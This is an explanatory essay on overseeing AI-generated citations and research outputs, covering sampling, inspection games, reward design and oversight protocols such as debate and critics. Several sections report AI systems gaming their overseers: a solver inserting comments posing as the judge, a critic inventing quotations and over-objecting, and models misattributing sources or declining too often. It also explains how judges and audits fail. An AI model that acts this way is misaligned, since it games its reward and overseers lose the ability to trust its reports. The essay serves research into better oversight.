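The observations show that some of these errors are easy to find. A direct question often revealed them, although the tests and the summary had not. Greenblatt estimated about a 70% chance that the problem would be greatly reduced within a year for tasks like these, but thought it very likely to persist on tasks where experts disagree and no program can check the result.

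### Why citation errors may have shifted

Early evaluations of AI citations found many invented references, while recent ones find mostly real sources that don't support the claim. This shift may be due to training on checks that a source exists, or to other changes that happened at the same time.

Search tools probably explain most of the fall in fabrication, because a model that retrieves a paper can copy its details instead of recalling them. The recent models that Topaz and colleagues tested worked from memory and still invented many references, whereas Jeong's agents, which could search databases, did not. This suggests that training has not taught models to stop inventing references without search. Training may still have contributed by teaching models when to search and how to use the results. Filters in some search tools also remove any fabrications that remain.

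The tasks have also become harder. A long report makes more claims than a short answer and often draws on many sources, so there are more chances to attach a fact to the wrong page. In the experiment by Onweller and colleagues, the support rate fell when the same models could make more searches, so training cannot have caused the drop. This result is the clearest evidence that the way people use a system can increase misattribution on its own.

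Part of the apparent shift comes from what researchers measured. Studies that counted invented references often did not test whether the real ones supported the claims they were cited for, so nobody knows how many misattributions the earlier models produced. Liu, Zhang and Liang did test for support in 2023 and found that misattribution was already common when search-based systems were new.

Optimization pressure could also have contributed to the change in citation errors. People may prefer answers with more citations, and a developer may reward working links without checking the pages' content. But the change would look much the same without such pressure, so it is weak evidence for it. A stronger test would give the same questions and search results to two versions of a model that differ only in whether training rewarded working links. If the rewarded version misattributed a larger share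 of its claims, neither better search nor longer reports could be the cause.

The same comparison could show whether rewarding support reduces misattribution. The results from Arunkumar and colleagues give some reason for optimism, since the model cited better reasons when the reward was exact, but also reason for caution about rewards that are nearly right. In practice, a judge model would have to provide the support reward, and the judges Verma tested often accepted the wrong page of the right case. A model trained against such a judge would learn to cite the right document, but the wrong page would often earn it the same reward as the right one.

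## How to spend a limited amount of checking

Researchers already ration the time they spend checking citations. They say they look up references, which is quick, more consistently than they confirm that a cited paper contains the claim, which is slow. *GhostCite* (2026) reports a survey of 94 people in computer science. Of the 75 who used AI tools for research, at least 77% said they always look up a reference that such a tool gives them, even if it looks perfect. In the same survey, 57% said they always make sure that a cited paper contains the claim.

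Other answers suggest less care. About 41% of the 94 respondents had copied a ready-made reference from the internet without checking it, although two thirds of them said they rarely did so. Of the 30 respondents who also answered as peer reviewers, seven said they check reference lists carefully, 18 said they skim them, and five said they don't look at them. Half had rarely or never followed a DOI to confirm that a paper exists.

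People may overstate their diligence in surveys, but published papers contain traces of what they did. *GhostCite* also describes 16 papers at three AI conferences that gave the same wrong title for one well-known paper, possibly because the "cite" button on a conference website supplied it. Simkin and Roychowdhury used the spread of misprints to estimate how often authors cite papers they haven't read. *sciwrite-lint* (2026) gives their estimate as 70–90% of citations. A shared misprint proves only that somebody copied the reference, so the estimate also depends on assumptions about whether they had read the paper.

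In *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 peer reviewers and surveyed 203 more. They found that reviewers choose what to check mainly by how much a claim matters. One interviewee said that a paper might have a hundred citations but only three to five truly important ones. Reviewers looked hardest at cited papers whose methods the submission used or whose results it compared with its own, and tended to skip background citations that seemed reasonable. Few said they checked almost all citations to work they did not know. Time was the most common obstacle (88%), followed by difficulty finding the relevant statement in the source (63%).

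Fewer than 5% of the researchers Fang and colleagues invited completed the survey, so those who care about citations may be overrepresented. Fang and colleagues also examined the reviewer instructions of six conferences. Only ICLR told reviewers to look up cited work, and none of the six specified how many citations to check or which ones.

### When a check is worth its cost

An overseer should check an item if

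p × c × h > k

where p is the probability that the item is wrong, c is the chance that the check catches the error if there is one, h is the harm that catching it would prevent, and k is the cost of the check. If the budget doesn't cover every item that meets this condition, the overseer should start with those that prevent the most expected harm per dollar, which means the highest values of pch/k.

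The reviewers whom Fang and colleagues interviewed were mostly thinking about h, but the other terms matter just as much. A reviewer from another field may have a very low c for a paper's most important citation, so it makes sense to send it to a specialist. A tool that finds the relevant passage lowers k. When Fang and colleagues asked an open question about useful tools, 35% of reviewers wanted help finding the passage, and only 7% wanted a check that the source exists.

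The probability of error depends on the system and the subject. When Rao and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, 17.4% of its links on healthcare did not resolve, compared with 4.0% of those on mathematics. Overseers would need similar figures for misattributions, which may follow a different pattern.

The harm term depends on who suffers the harm. Catalini and colleagues argue that companies will pay for expert verification where they are liable for failures, as in medicine or finance, and will skip it where the harm is diffuse or takes years to appear. Suppose a check costs $2.50 and has a 1% chance of preventing a $1,000 loss. The check is worth $10 to society, but a company that would bear only a tenth of the loss gains $1 from it, so the company won't pay for it.

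### Why cheap checks go first

In the earlier example, a model wrote 1,000 citations, 40 of which were fabricated, and an existence check removed 38 of the fabrications. If that check costs half a cent per citation, the total is $5. Without it, readers would have searched for support in 38 papers that don't exist. One study paid $2.50 per judgement against web pages, and at that price the 38 searches would have cost $95. The existence check therefore pays for itself, even without counting any harm it prevents.

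If one failed check is enough to reject an item, and the checks find unrelated errors, the cheapest order starts with the check that rejects the most items per dollar. This is often an automatic check, even when a careful reader would find more errors.

False alarms and undecided cases add to the work of checking. When Rao and colleagues used a real browser to open 600 links that their checker could not classify, 89% led to pages that were live or merely blocked automated requests. At that rate, if 150 of 1,000 links are undecided, a person who opens all 150 will find only about 17 bad ones. The person would spend less time if a program opened the undecided links in a browser first and left only those that still failed.

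When an output passes a check, an overseer should become less suspicious only of the errors that the check can detect. In the example, the existence check cuts the probability that a citation is a fabrication from 4% to 0.2%. The probability that it is a misattribution rises slightly, from 15.0% to 15.6%, because the check removed other citations but no misattributions. A reader who skims the source because the link works is more likely to miss a misattribution, which the link check can't detect.

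Failing a cheap check can be stronger evidence about the rest of the work than passing one. One reviewer in the interviews said that finding a mistake changes how they see the whole paper. This is reasonable when the mistake is an invented reference, since an author who did not notice it probably did not try to read the source. Working links are much weaker evidence of care, because a careless author can also get them from a search tool.

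### Where to send an expert

The 962 citations that pass the existence check contain 152 errors. Suppose a support judge flags 80% of the errors and 10% of the sound citations, and an expert who reads a citation's source catches 90% of errors.

| Group | Citations | Errors | Errors found per 100 citations read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the judge | 203 | 122 | 54 |
| Not flagged | 759 | 30 | 4 |
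| All | 962 | 152 | 14 |

The expert will find about 109 errors by reading the 203 flagged citations, compared with about 29 by reading 203 citations at random. Using the judge's flags therefore lets the expert find nearly four times as many errors in the same number of citations, even though 81 of the flags are false alarms. This advantage depends on the assumed rates, and real judges vary widely in both.

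The order in which citations are read should depend on how much harm an error would cause as well as on the judge's verdict. At $2.50 per reading, a flagged citation is worth reading if catching an error would prevent at least about $5 of harm, and an unflagged one if it would prevent at least about $70. An unflagged citation supporting a drug dose should therefore be read before a flagged one in a background paragraph.

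### Reading some of what the judge accepts

After the expert has read every flagged citation, about 43 errors remain, 30 of them in citations the judge accepted. An overseer who reads only flagged citations cannot know how many errors are in the accepted ones.

This becomes a problem when conditions change. Suppose the judge flags fewer citations in the next batch of 962, and the expert confirms half as many errors among the flagged citations as before. The model may have improved, or the judge may be missing a larger share of its errors, which could happen if a developer trained the model against that judge. The table compares the two cases.

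| | The model makes half as many errors | The judge catches half as many errors |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the batch | 76 | 152 |
| Flagged citations | 149 | 142 |
| Errors among flagged citations | 61 | 61 |
| Errors among unflagged citations | 15 | 91 |

From the flagged citations alone, the overseer can hardly tell whether the model has improved or the judge has deteriorated. If the expert also reads 50 randomly chosen unflagged citations, they will find about one error on average in the first case and about five in the second.

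Fifty readings of flagged citations would find about 27 errors, while fifty readings of randomly chosen unflagged ones would find about two, so an overseer who reads the unflagged ones catches roughly 25 fewer errors per batch. Reading only ten unflagged citations per batch reduces that loss to about five errors, and ten batches still add up to a sample of 100. However, a change in the model or the judge takes longer to detect this way.

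Expert readings can also improve the judge, though the best citations to read for that purpose may be different. In a synthetic programming test, Reddy and Karmakar retrained a judge on the true scores of selected programs. Scores for the 300 programs that the judge had ranked highest helped more than scores for 3,000 random ones. When people use whatever the judge prefers, the mistakes that get through are those it ranked highly. Choosing the programs that a group of models disagreed about most, a standard way to reduce the number of labels needed, was barely better than choosing at random.

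The advantage disappeared on real code, where the judge was very weak. The 240 programs the judge ranked highest did no better than 720 random ones, probably because the programs a weak judge ranks highest reveal little about where it goes wrong. Reddy and Karmakar also found that showing a language model a record of its past misjudgements made its scores less accurate, while training a small separate model to correct the scores reduced their error by 59%.

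### What a random sample can establish

Suppose an expert reads 300 random citations and finds no errors. If the true error rate were p, the chance of finding none would be (1 − p)^300. At p = 1% that chance is about 5%, so the overseer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. At three minutes per citation, the reading takes 15 hours.

The calculation assumes that the expert notices every error. If the expert misses half of them, the sample bounds only the rate of noticeable errors at 1%, and the total rate could be as high as 2%. In general, a sample of n citations with no errors gives an upper bound of roughly

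3 / (n × c)

where c is the share of errors that the expert catches. An overseer can estimate c by planting errors among the citations, but the result will be too high if the planted errors are easier to spot than the model's own. If c is zero for some kind of error, no sample size gives any bound on it.

Rare errors take large samples to find. If one citation in 1,000 is wrong, a random sample of 300 will contain no errors about 74% of the time. *The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026) proves a related result about calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. In the worst case, no method can detect poor calibration if the sample is too small to contain about one expected error. Citation error rates are a different quantity, but measuring them is similarly difficult, because a more accurate system takes more checking to show how accurate it is.

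Random sampling is a poor defence against errors that are both very rare and very harmful. A sample of 300 citations may show that few in a medical report are bad and still miss the one that supports a fatal dose. The overseer has to identify the claims that would cause serious harm if wrong and check all of them.

A bound also applies only to the kind of work the expert sampled. A result from short answers is weak evidence about long reports, and the expert needs a new sample for each new version of the model.

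### Combining the judge's verdicts with the expert's

Overseers often have a judge's verdict on every citation and an expert's verdict on a few. *Prediction-powered inference*, a statistical method that Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines them. It starts from the judge's count and uses the expert's random sample to correct it. For counting errors, the simplest version is

estimated errors = flags + (N / n) × (missed errors − false alarms)

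Here N is the total number of citations, n is the number in the sample, and the expert counts the judge's missed errors and false alarms in the sample.

Suppose the judge counts 203 errors among the 962 citations. The expert reads 200 of the 962 at random and finds six errors that the judge missed and 17 false alarms. Each citation in the sample represents 962/200 = 4.81 citations, so the corrected estimate is 203 + 4.81 × (6 − 17), or about 150, close to the true figure of 152.

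The judge's mistakes make this estimate less precise but don't bias it, because the random sample measures them. In this example, the simple version reduces the variance by only about 15% compared with using the expert's 200 verdicts alone. A later version gives an unreliable judge less weight and reduces the variance by about 39%, which makes the 200 verdicts as informative as about 330 without the judge.

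The expert's mistakes bias the result. If the expert misses 10% of errors, the estimate will be about 10% too low, and using a better judge won't fix it. More automatic judging can't replace the sample either. Wang shows that any method that uses no true labels will fail to distinguish some well-calibrated models from some badly calibrated ones.

### When authors respond to inspection

The calculations so far treat errors as fixed, but people who expect a check may change what they do. Economists study this with *inspection games*. Suppose an author can save effort by citing papers without reading them. The shortcut is worth g if nobody discovers it. If the overseer discovers it, the author loses that gain and pays a penalty L. The overseer inspects a share r of the work and detects a shortcut in inspected work with probability d. The author's average payoff from the shortcut is

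(1 − rd) × g − rd × L

Honest work pays zero on this scale, so the shortcut stops being worthwhile once

r ≥ g / (d × (g + L))

With a gain of 1 and a penalty of 9, the overseer needs the following inspection rates.

| Chance of detecting a shortcut in inspected work | Inspection rate needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 10% |
| 80% | 12.5% |
| 30% | 33% |
| 10% | 100% |
| Below 10% | No rate is enough |

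Checking that every cited source exists does nothing to deter misattribution, because the check can't detect it. A specialist who reads one citation in nine and catches 90% of the errors in those would deter it, if the author knew about the inspections and the penalty was large enough.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a data protection auditor who inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls and detects 80% of the deficiencies in those inspected. The chance of catching a given deficiency is 0.8 × 8/20, or 32%, in one audit and about 69% over three. The book concludes that better detection or better targeting is more useful than more auditors. But in this formula, raising the detection rate by 25% has the same effect as inspecting 25% more controls. The conclusion therefore depends on detection being cheaper to improve, as it may be when a program can help.

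The three-year figure also assumes that each audit has an independent chance of finding the problem. An auditor who doesn't recognise a particular deficiency may miss it every year. Repeated checks by the same support judge have this weakness too.

When inspection is predictable, those being inspected may take shortcuts where the overseer doesn't look. If reviewers read only the citations behind a paper's methods, authors can be careless with the background citations without being caught. Checking a small random sample of background citations creates some risk of being caught, but it won't deter anyone if that risk is too low to outweigh the benefit of carelessness. An overseer who can't inspect every category often enough to deter shortcuts can sometimes do better by announcing a sufficient inspection rate for the most important one than by spreading the same number of inspections across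 all of them.

*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) derives policies for auditing agents who game the system in this way. It leaves open how to audit when verification is noisy or partial, as it usually is for citations.

Evidence that random checks discipline AI agents is still limited. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) describes experiments in which an auditor spot-checked a few claims in an agent's report. In one setting, the audits detected many non-compliant claims, and the rate of bad approvals was only 0.4%. Under stricter punishment, the agent complied more and failed 17% of audits. The paper attributes the good results partly to deterrence, but the experiments also used a cautious approval rule, which could have prevented bad approvals even if the agent had ignored the threat of an audit.

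### Who keeps the inspector working

The threshold holds only if the overseer inspects at the promised rate, but an overseer who finds nothing wrong for months will be tempted to stop inspecting.

Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, model this with an AI "solver" that produces work and an AI "auditor" that decides whether to examine it. In their version the solver keeps its gain from misbehaving even if the auditor catches it, so the thresholds are slightly different. Both players respond to their rewards, and the only balance point is one at which the solver sometimes misbehaves and the auditor sometimes audits:

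audit rate = gain from misbehaving / (reward for good work − reward when caught)

share of good work = (reward for a catch − cost of an audit) / (reward for a catch + cost of a false alarm)

The solver's penalty affects the audit rate but not the share of good work. Suppose the gain from misbehaving is 1 and being caught lowers the solver's reward by 10. The auditor then examines 10% of the work. If a catch raises the auditor's reward by 1, an audit lowers it by 0.1 and a false alarm lowers it by 0.2, then 75% of the work is good. Doubling the solver's penalty halves the audit rate to 5% but leaves the share of good work at 75%, because the auditor checks less until misbehaving is as attractive to the solver as before.

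An overseer can avoid this by committing to an inspection rate in advance. For example, a conference could publish a rule that it will check a random 10% of the citations in every accepted paper, and pay the checkers whether or not they find errors. With a fixed inspection rate, a larger penalty does deter shortcuts. But a large penalty is hard to justify when inspectors make mistakes, because some of the people penalized will be innocent.

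### Which reports to verify

Economists have also asked which reports an overseer should pay to verify. In Robert Townsend's model of *costly state verification* (1979), a borrower knows how well a business has done, and the lender can find out only by paying for an audit. A borrower who repays in full has nothing to gain by lying, but one who says the money is gone may be hiding it. The lender therefore audits only borrowers who say they can't pay, and the contract looks like ordinary debt with bankruptcy. Later work by Mookherjee and Png showed that auditing such reports at random is often cheaper than auditing all of them.

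AI overseers should check the reports that a system would benefit from making falsely. If training rewards finished work, "the task is complete" needs checking more than "I could not find a source". But if an admission of failure earns a reward and nobody checks it, the system may learn to give up too easily. When Agarwal and colleagues trained a programming model without an auditor and rewarded it for declining to answer, it ended up declining almost every problem.

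Overseers also have to consider the work they can't verify at all. Holmström and Milgrom found that workers neglect tasks that are hard to measure, which implies that an employer should sometimes weaken the reward for what is easy to measure. A developer who can count citations but lacks the resources to check whether the sources support the claims might do better not to reward the number of citations. Rewarding working links is less worrying if a tool makes them nearly effortless to get right, because the reward then takes little effort away from reading the sources.

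### How a trained model differs from a strategic author

Once a model is trained, inspecting its work won't make its later work more careful unless someone uses the results to retrain it, changes its instructions, or gives it some other sign that it is being inspected. A human author can change course the same day they hear about an inspection rule, but a language model's parameters change only when someone trains it. Agarwal and colleagues therefore use "incentive" in a limited sense, to mean that training makes a behaviour more likely, whether or not the model reasons about rewards.

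Slow adjustment can help the overseer. A strategic author would go back to shortcuts as soon as inspections stopped, but a model keeps the habits it has learned until further training changes them. So a developer could in principle inspect heavily during training and lightly afterwards. Agarwal and colleagues argue from the same fact for changing the rewards during training. This may keep a solver and an auditor at a point where the work is good and audits are rare, even though two strategic players would not stay there.

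They tested this on a coding model with 7 billion parameters. When a program adjusted the rewards during training, the share of outputs that were wrong solutions fell from 62% to 29%, while it stayed near 60% with several versions of fixed rewards. On a separate set of problems, the share was 57% with adjusted rewards and 84% with one of the fixed versions. But the model trained with adjusted rewards also declined to answer much more often, and it solved fewer of those problems overall. Each result comes from a single training run.

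Rare penalties also affect a model differently than they affect a person. A person may avoid a shortcut because of a small chance of a huge fine. A model learns from the outputs it happens to produce, and some training methods shrink large penalties. For example, the usual version of GRPO divides each output's distance from its group's average reward by the spread of rewards in the group. A huge penalty widens that spread, which reduces the penalty's effect.

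Suppose a group has four honest outputs that earn 0 and four shortcuts that earn 1 each, or −9 if the overseer catches them. The total push towards shortcuts is 4 units if none is caught, but catching one turns it into a push away from them of slightly less than 1 unit. For groups like this, training favours shortcuts on average until the overseer catches about 28% of them, although a strategic author would stop taking them at 10%. Even an unlimited penalty would only lower the training threshold to about 25%. Using a version of the training method that does not divide by the spread of the group's rewards would lower it to 10%.

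The inspection game also assumes that the author could have done the work properly. Some misattributions may occur because a model mixes up which page a fact came from. Punishing those errors may teach it to make fewer claims before it learns to read more accurately, so an overseer should track how much useful work the model still does as well as its error rate.

The inspected tasks have to resemble those the model handles in ordinary use. If a developer inspects only short medical answers during training, the model may learn to cite carefully only in those. Drawing the inspected work at random from every kind of task the model will face makes this less likely.

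## What oversight protocols do about errors that are costly to find

Sampling and inspection help an overseer decide which citations to read, but each reading still takes as long as before. *Oversight protocols* are procedures in which AI systems do part of the checking, for instance by quoting their evidence or by arguing against each other in front of a judge. A protocol helps with misattributions if the overseer can find them with less work. Higher overall accuracy is weaker evidence that a protocol works, because an overseer who always agrees with a model that is usually right will also usually be right, but will catch none of its errors.

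### Word-for-word quotations

A system can save the overseer time by showing the passage that backs each answer. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a DeepMind question-answering system that does this. It sends the question to Google Search and passes the pages it finds to a language model, which writes an answer, the title of a document and a quotation from that document. As the model writes the quotation, the program allows only text that matches the source exactly, so the model can't invent a quotation. Without this restriction, the model quoted perfectly about 75% of the time after its first stage of training.

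Human raters judged whether each GopherCite answer was a plausible reply and whether its quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. The answers passed both tests on 80% of a set of factual questions and 67% of a set of questions that asked for explanations. When GopherCite declined to answer the third of questions on which its confidence was lowest, these rates rose to 90% and 80%.

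The raters used the quotation and the document's title to judge whether an answer was supported, so a passage that misleads out of context could pass. Training favoured the answers that raters preferred, so it did not discourage such passages. Menick and colleagues acknowledged that the model sometimes selected misleading evidence, even from authoritative sources, and suggested debate between models as a possible remedy.

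Guan's timings showed that quotations make the support check faster. But a quotation that is unfair to its source takes as long to detect as before, because the reader has to open the source and read the surrounding text.

Current models are much better at quoting a source word for word than at choosing quotations that fully support their claims. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Claude Opus 5 attached word-for-word quotations to 98.0% of its clinical claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of the claims. About 61 of every 100 claims therefore had a real quotation that left at least one detail unsupported, and a program that only searched for the quoted words would have passed them all. Many of these gaps may be small, since the study required support for every detail.

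Even that search can raise false alarms. *GRACE* (2026), a set of questions about Canadian law, includes answers in which a model joined the opening words of a legal provision to the subparagraph that applied, leaving out the text between them. This is a legitimate way to quote a statute, but a plain text search would have classed it as a fabrication. *GRACE* therefore accepted a quotation if each of its fragments appeared in the law. This removes the false alarms but makes the check weaker, because the missing text could contain an exception. A checker could reduce the risk by marking each gap for the reader.

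### Debate

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed that two equally capable models argue for opposite answers to a question. A judge, either a person or a weaker model, reads the exchange and picks a winner, and training rewards the winner. A debater that misrepresents a source gives its opponent an easy way to win. The proposal depends on lies being harder to defend than to refute, which would make honest argument the best strategy.

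Debate moves the work of searching from the judge to the debaters. Suppose one debater defends the claim that the vaccine's efficacy "remained" at about 91% by quoting the figure from the trial report. The opponent can quote the part of the same abstract that records a decline, and the judge only has to compare two short passages. Debate also helps when the source doesn't contain the claim. A reader working alone would have to read the whole paper to be sure of that. In a debate, the model defending the claim has a strong incentive to quote a supporting passage, so its failure to do so suggests that none exists.

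Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, using people, including members of a university debating team, as both debaters and judges. The questions were about science fiction stories of roughly 6,300 tokens, which the debaters had read and the judges had not. Each debater defended one of two answers in turns of up to 750 characters, of which 250 could be quotation. The software provided an existence check by highlighting any text that matched the story, so judges knew which quotations were real. The opponent had to supply whatever context a real quotation left out.

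The comparison was with *consultancy*, in which a single debater argues for an assigned answer and the judge asks questions. The assigned answer is wrong half the time. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar experiment with GPT-4-Turbo as the debaters and both people and models as judges. The table shows how often the judges chose the right answer.

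| Study | Debaters | Judges | Judge alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | about 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | about 50% | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | A model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

With human debaters, debate was also more efficient. Judges saw 3.5% of the story on average, compared with 5.8% in consultancy, and finished in 2.7 rounds instead of 4.0. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get the decisive evidence out of a dishonest consultant. An opponent can supply that evidence, but in 46% of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the honest debater had failed to present important evidence. The 52% and 46% figures are each based on only about 25 wrong verdicts.

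GPT-4 gave no such advantage in 2023, partly because it debated poorly. It quoted less than half as much new text per round as the human debaters did and often repeated itself. It also defended wrong answers badly, which made its consultancies easier to judge.

Khan and colleagues tested how much their quotation tool mattered. The tool checked each quotation against the story and marked it as verified or unverified. Judges were less accurate when debaters could argue but not quote, because lying was easier. They were more accurate when debaters could only quote than when debaters could both quote and argue, so the arguments helped the wrong side more than the right one. Model judges sometimes believed unverified quotations even when told to ignore them.

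In the same study, Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the debaters were by generating several arguments and keeping the one a model rated most convincing. As persuasiveness rose, judges of debates became more accurate and judges of consultancies less accurate. Wen and colleagues found that pressure to win approval made a model's errors harder to catch, so it's encouraging that an opponent could reverse this effect. However, Khan and colleagues selected among arguments without training the debaters, and their models' earlier training had already favoured honesty.

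In both experiments the debaters could also see all the relevant evidence. Debating a citation may require searching for trials that the answer left out, and a debater can't use trials it doesn't find. Khan and colleagues leave open whether debate works as well when the evidence is spread across the scientific literature.

### Stricter tests

Comparing debate with consultancy makes debate look good too easily. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, point out that hearing both sides is almost bound to be better than hearing only the wrong side half the time. They also object to using the judge's accuracy as the measure. A judge who believes everything a truthful model tells it will be very accurate, although no oversight is taking place. They propose measuring how much a protocol favours honesty:

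score difference = log p(true) − log p(false)

Here p(true) is the probability that the judge gives the true answer after a model has argued for it, and p(false) is the probability that the judge gives the false answer after a model has argued for that. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their natural logarithms is about 0.29. For the judge who believes everything, both probabilities are 1 and the difference is zero. In a test with 100 school mathematics problems, debate scored highest, and consultancy did worse than a judge who decided alone. The test used only one judge model, so it mainly demonstrates the measure.

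*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on ten little-known scientific and technological topics, such as mirror life. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements in three short turns each, with no hidden text to quote from. The human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, but stayed about the same with a consultancy (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

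This is a real improvement, but judges choosing between two statements were right 57.6% of the time, which is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The paper also reports that the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the statistical test does not support that (p = 1.0). Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall could be due to chance.

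People's uncertainty may explain some of the difficulty. In experiments described in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), models tried to persuade people of true and false claims. When people were unsure of the answer, the models persuaded them of both equally well. False claims were less persuasive than true ones only when people were already confident of the truth. Overseers need debate most when they are unsure, so they can't count on the truth being more persuasive. The protocol has to give it an advantage, such as verified evidence or an opponent who knows where the weak point is.

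### Critics

A *critic* is a model that looks for flaws in another model's work. A good criticism turns an open-ended search into a narrow question, such as whether a program fails on one particular input. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) summarises earlier work in which criticisms written by models helped people find flaws in summaries and code, though the critics also reported flaws that did not exist. Larger models were better critics, but their own work was harder to criticise.

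Elasky and colleagues then tested critics on 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles, with a judge that could see the whole problem and the proposed answer. One model proposed a solution, and the critic agreed or disagreed and gave reasons. In three of five model pairings, the critic reduced the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted by 7.3–10.0 percentage points compared with consultancy, while the judge rejected correct answers about as often.

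In the other two pairings the critic had no effect. It was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Its presence also led the judge to do much less checking of its own and to repeat the critic's opinion as testimony. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but an overseer can test in advance whether the critic beats the judge on tasks with known answers and whether the judge checks what the critic reports. A single round of criticism gave almost all of the benefit, and further rebuttals took more resources without improving the verdicts.

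In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one Gemini model as both solver and critic on mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If a share r of the votes accepted it, the solver received a reward of r and the critic received 1 − r. The researchers used the known correct answers only to measure the results.

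Without a critic, the solver's rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. It learned to insert comments written as if by the judge or the critic, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer. The best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for training on the correct answers, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. The two-point gain is modest, but it matters more that accuracy did not collapse afterwards, because a developer without an answer key would not know when to stop training.

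The critic learned to exploit the judge too. In early runs it wrote longer and longer objections and won on almost every problem, until the researchers limited their length. It was told to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did, but later it rarely did because it received more reward for objecting. A critic trained this way will object to good work as well as bad, and an overseer who reads the objections has to spend time on both.

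When the researchers weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning before its verdict, the critic began to invent quotations from the solution. A text search like the one Khan and colleagues used would catch these with almost no effort. It would not catch the critic's other tactic, falsely claiming that the solver had misread the problem. Letting the solver reply brought accuracy close to the level reached with the stronger judge. Rebuttals can therefore help during training, even though they added nothing when Elasky and colleagues used finished models.

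Kenton and colleagues think debate training will lead models to exploit the judge unless developers restrict what the debaters can do. A 150-word limit, for example, keeps a critic from overwhelming the judge, but it may also keep the critic from explaining a subtle error.

### Splitting a task into parts

An overseer can also divide a hard question into easier ones. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises *iterated amplification* as training a model on a hard question by combining answers to easier subquestions. For a citation, the subquestions might be whether the source gives the figure, which patients the researchers studied and how long they followed them. Answering each one takes less expertise than judging the whole claim.

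The gains depend on asking the right subquestions. Recchia and colleagues had GPT-4 write six research questions to help people check each of its answers. Participants who received the questions were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those who did not. Experts judged only about 40% of the questions likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction. An automated version split each answer into separate facts, checked them with web searches and had another model combine the results, but it was no more accurate than asking a model directly.

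These were older models, and newer ones may write better questions. The difficulty may remain when a model writes the questions for checking its own work, because it has no basis for asking about a limitation it overlooked in a source. A critic rewarded for finding errors has more incentive to look for such limitations.

### Arguments with no visible flaw

Splitting an argument into very many steps can make an error harder to find. In *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described how a dishonest debater could use this by giving a long argument for a false conclusion in which every step looks plausible. The opponent may have good reason to think that some step is wrong but cannot identify which one.

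For example, suppose a debater claims that a 600-digit number, the product of two large primes, has no prime factor ending in 3. To support this, the debater divides the possible factors into a million ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no such factor. If the conclusion is false, at least one of the million claims is false. But neither debater can tell which one without factoring the number, and that would take more computing power than anyone has. If only one claim is false and the opponent challenges one at random, the judge will discover the error one time in a million.

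It would not help to let the opponent win by insisting that there must be a flaw somewhere. A dishonest debater could raise the same objection to a long, correct argument, and the judge could not tell the two cases apart.

In 2025 Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed *prover-estimator debate* as an answer. One model, the prover, divides its claim into smaller ones, and another, the estimator, gives each a probability without having to locate the flaw. The prover must then challenge a probability it considers wrong, and the debate continues on that smaller claim. In the factoring example, the estimator could give each of the million claims a probability of 99.9999%. If the claims were independent, the chance that all were true would be only about 37%, so the conclusion would remain in doubt. A prover that doesn't know where the flaw is can't show that any particular probability is too low.

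Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest debater can win this kind of debate with about as much computation as its opponent, but only if the argument is *stable*, meaning that small errors in the probabilities don't change the conclusion. A correct argument with a million essential steps is not stable, because tiny doubts about each step add up to a large doubt about the result. To avoid accepting false conclusions, the protocol therefore leaves some true ones unestablished. Nobody knows how many important scientific arguments are stable.

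Single citations are not very vulnerable to obfuscation, since a reader can check each one separately. A review that draws its conclusion from several hundred slightly overstated findings is more vulnerable, because a critic could challenge any one of them and win only a small correction.

### Judges who already favour an answer

Most of the judges in Michael and colleagues' experiment began with no opinion. But in practice, an overseer often knows the model's answer and that the model is usually right. Recchia and colleagues studied this situation and found signs of *confirmation bias*, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

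In the first study, 192 people answered questions about law, medicine and Lojban, a constructed language, with help from an OpenAI chatbot that was right 75% of the time. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. After talking to the chatbot, this group answered 73% of the questions correctly, compared with 69% for the other half. The study did not find a clear overall benefit from reading the two-sided arguments, and both groups scored lower than they would have by always accepting the chatbot's answer.

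The cases where the model was wrong are more informative for an overseer, because always accepting its answer would catch none of those errors. On these questions, people who had read both sides did better than those who had not. Recchia and colleagues did not plan this comparison in advance, so the result needs repeating, but debate should provide this kind of benefit.

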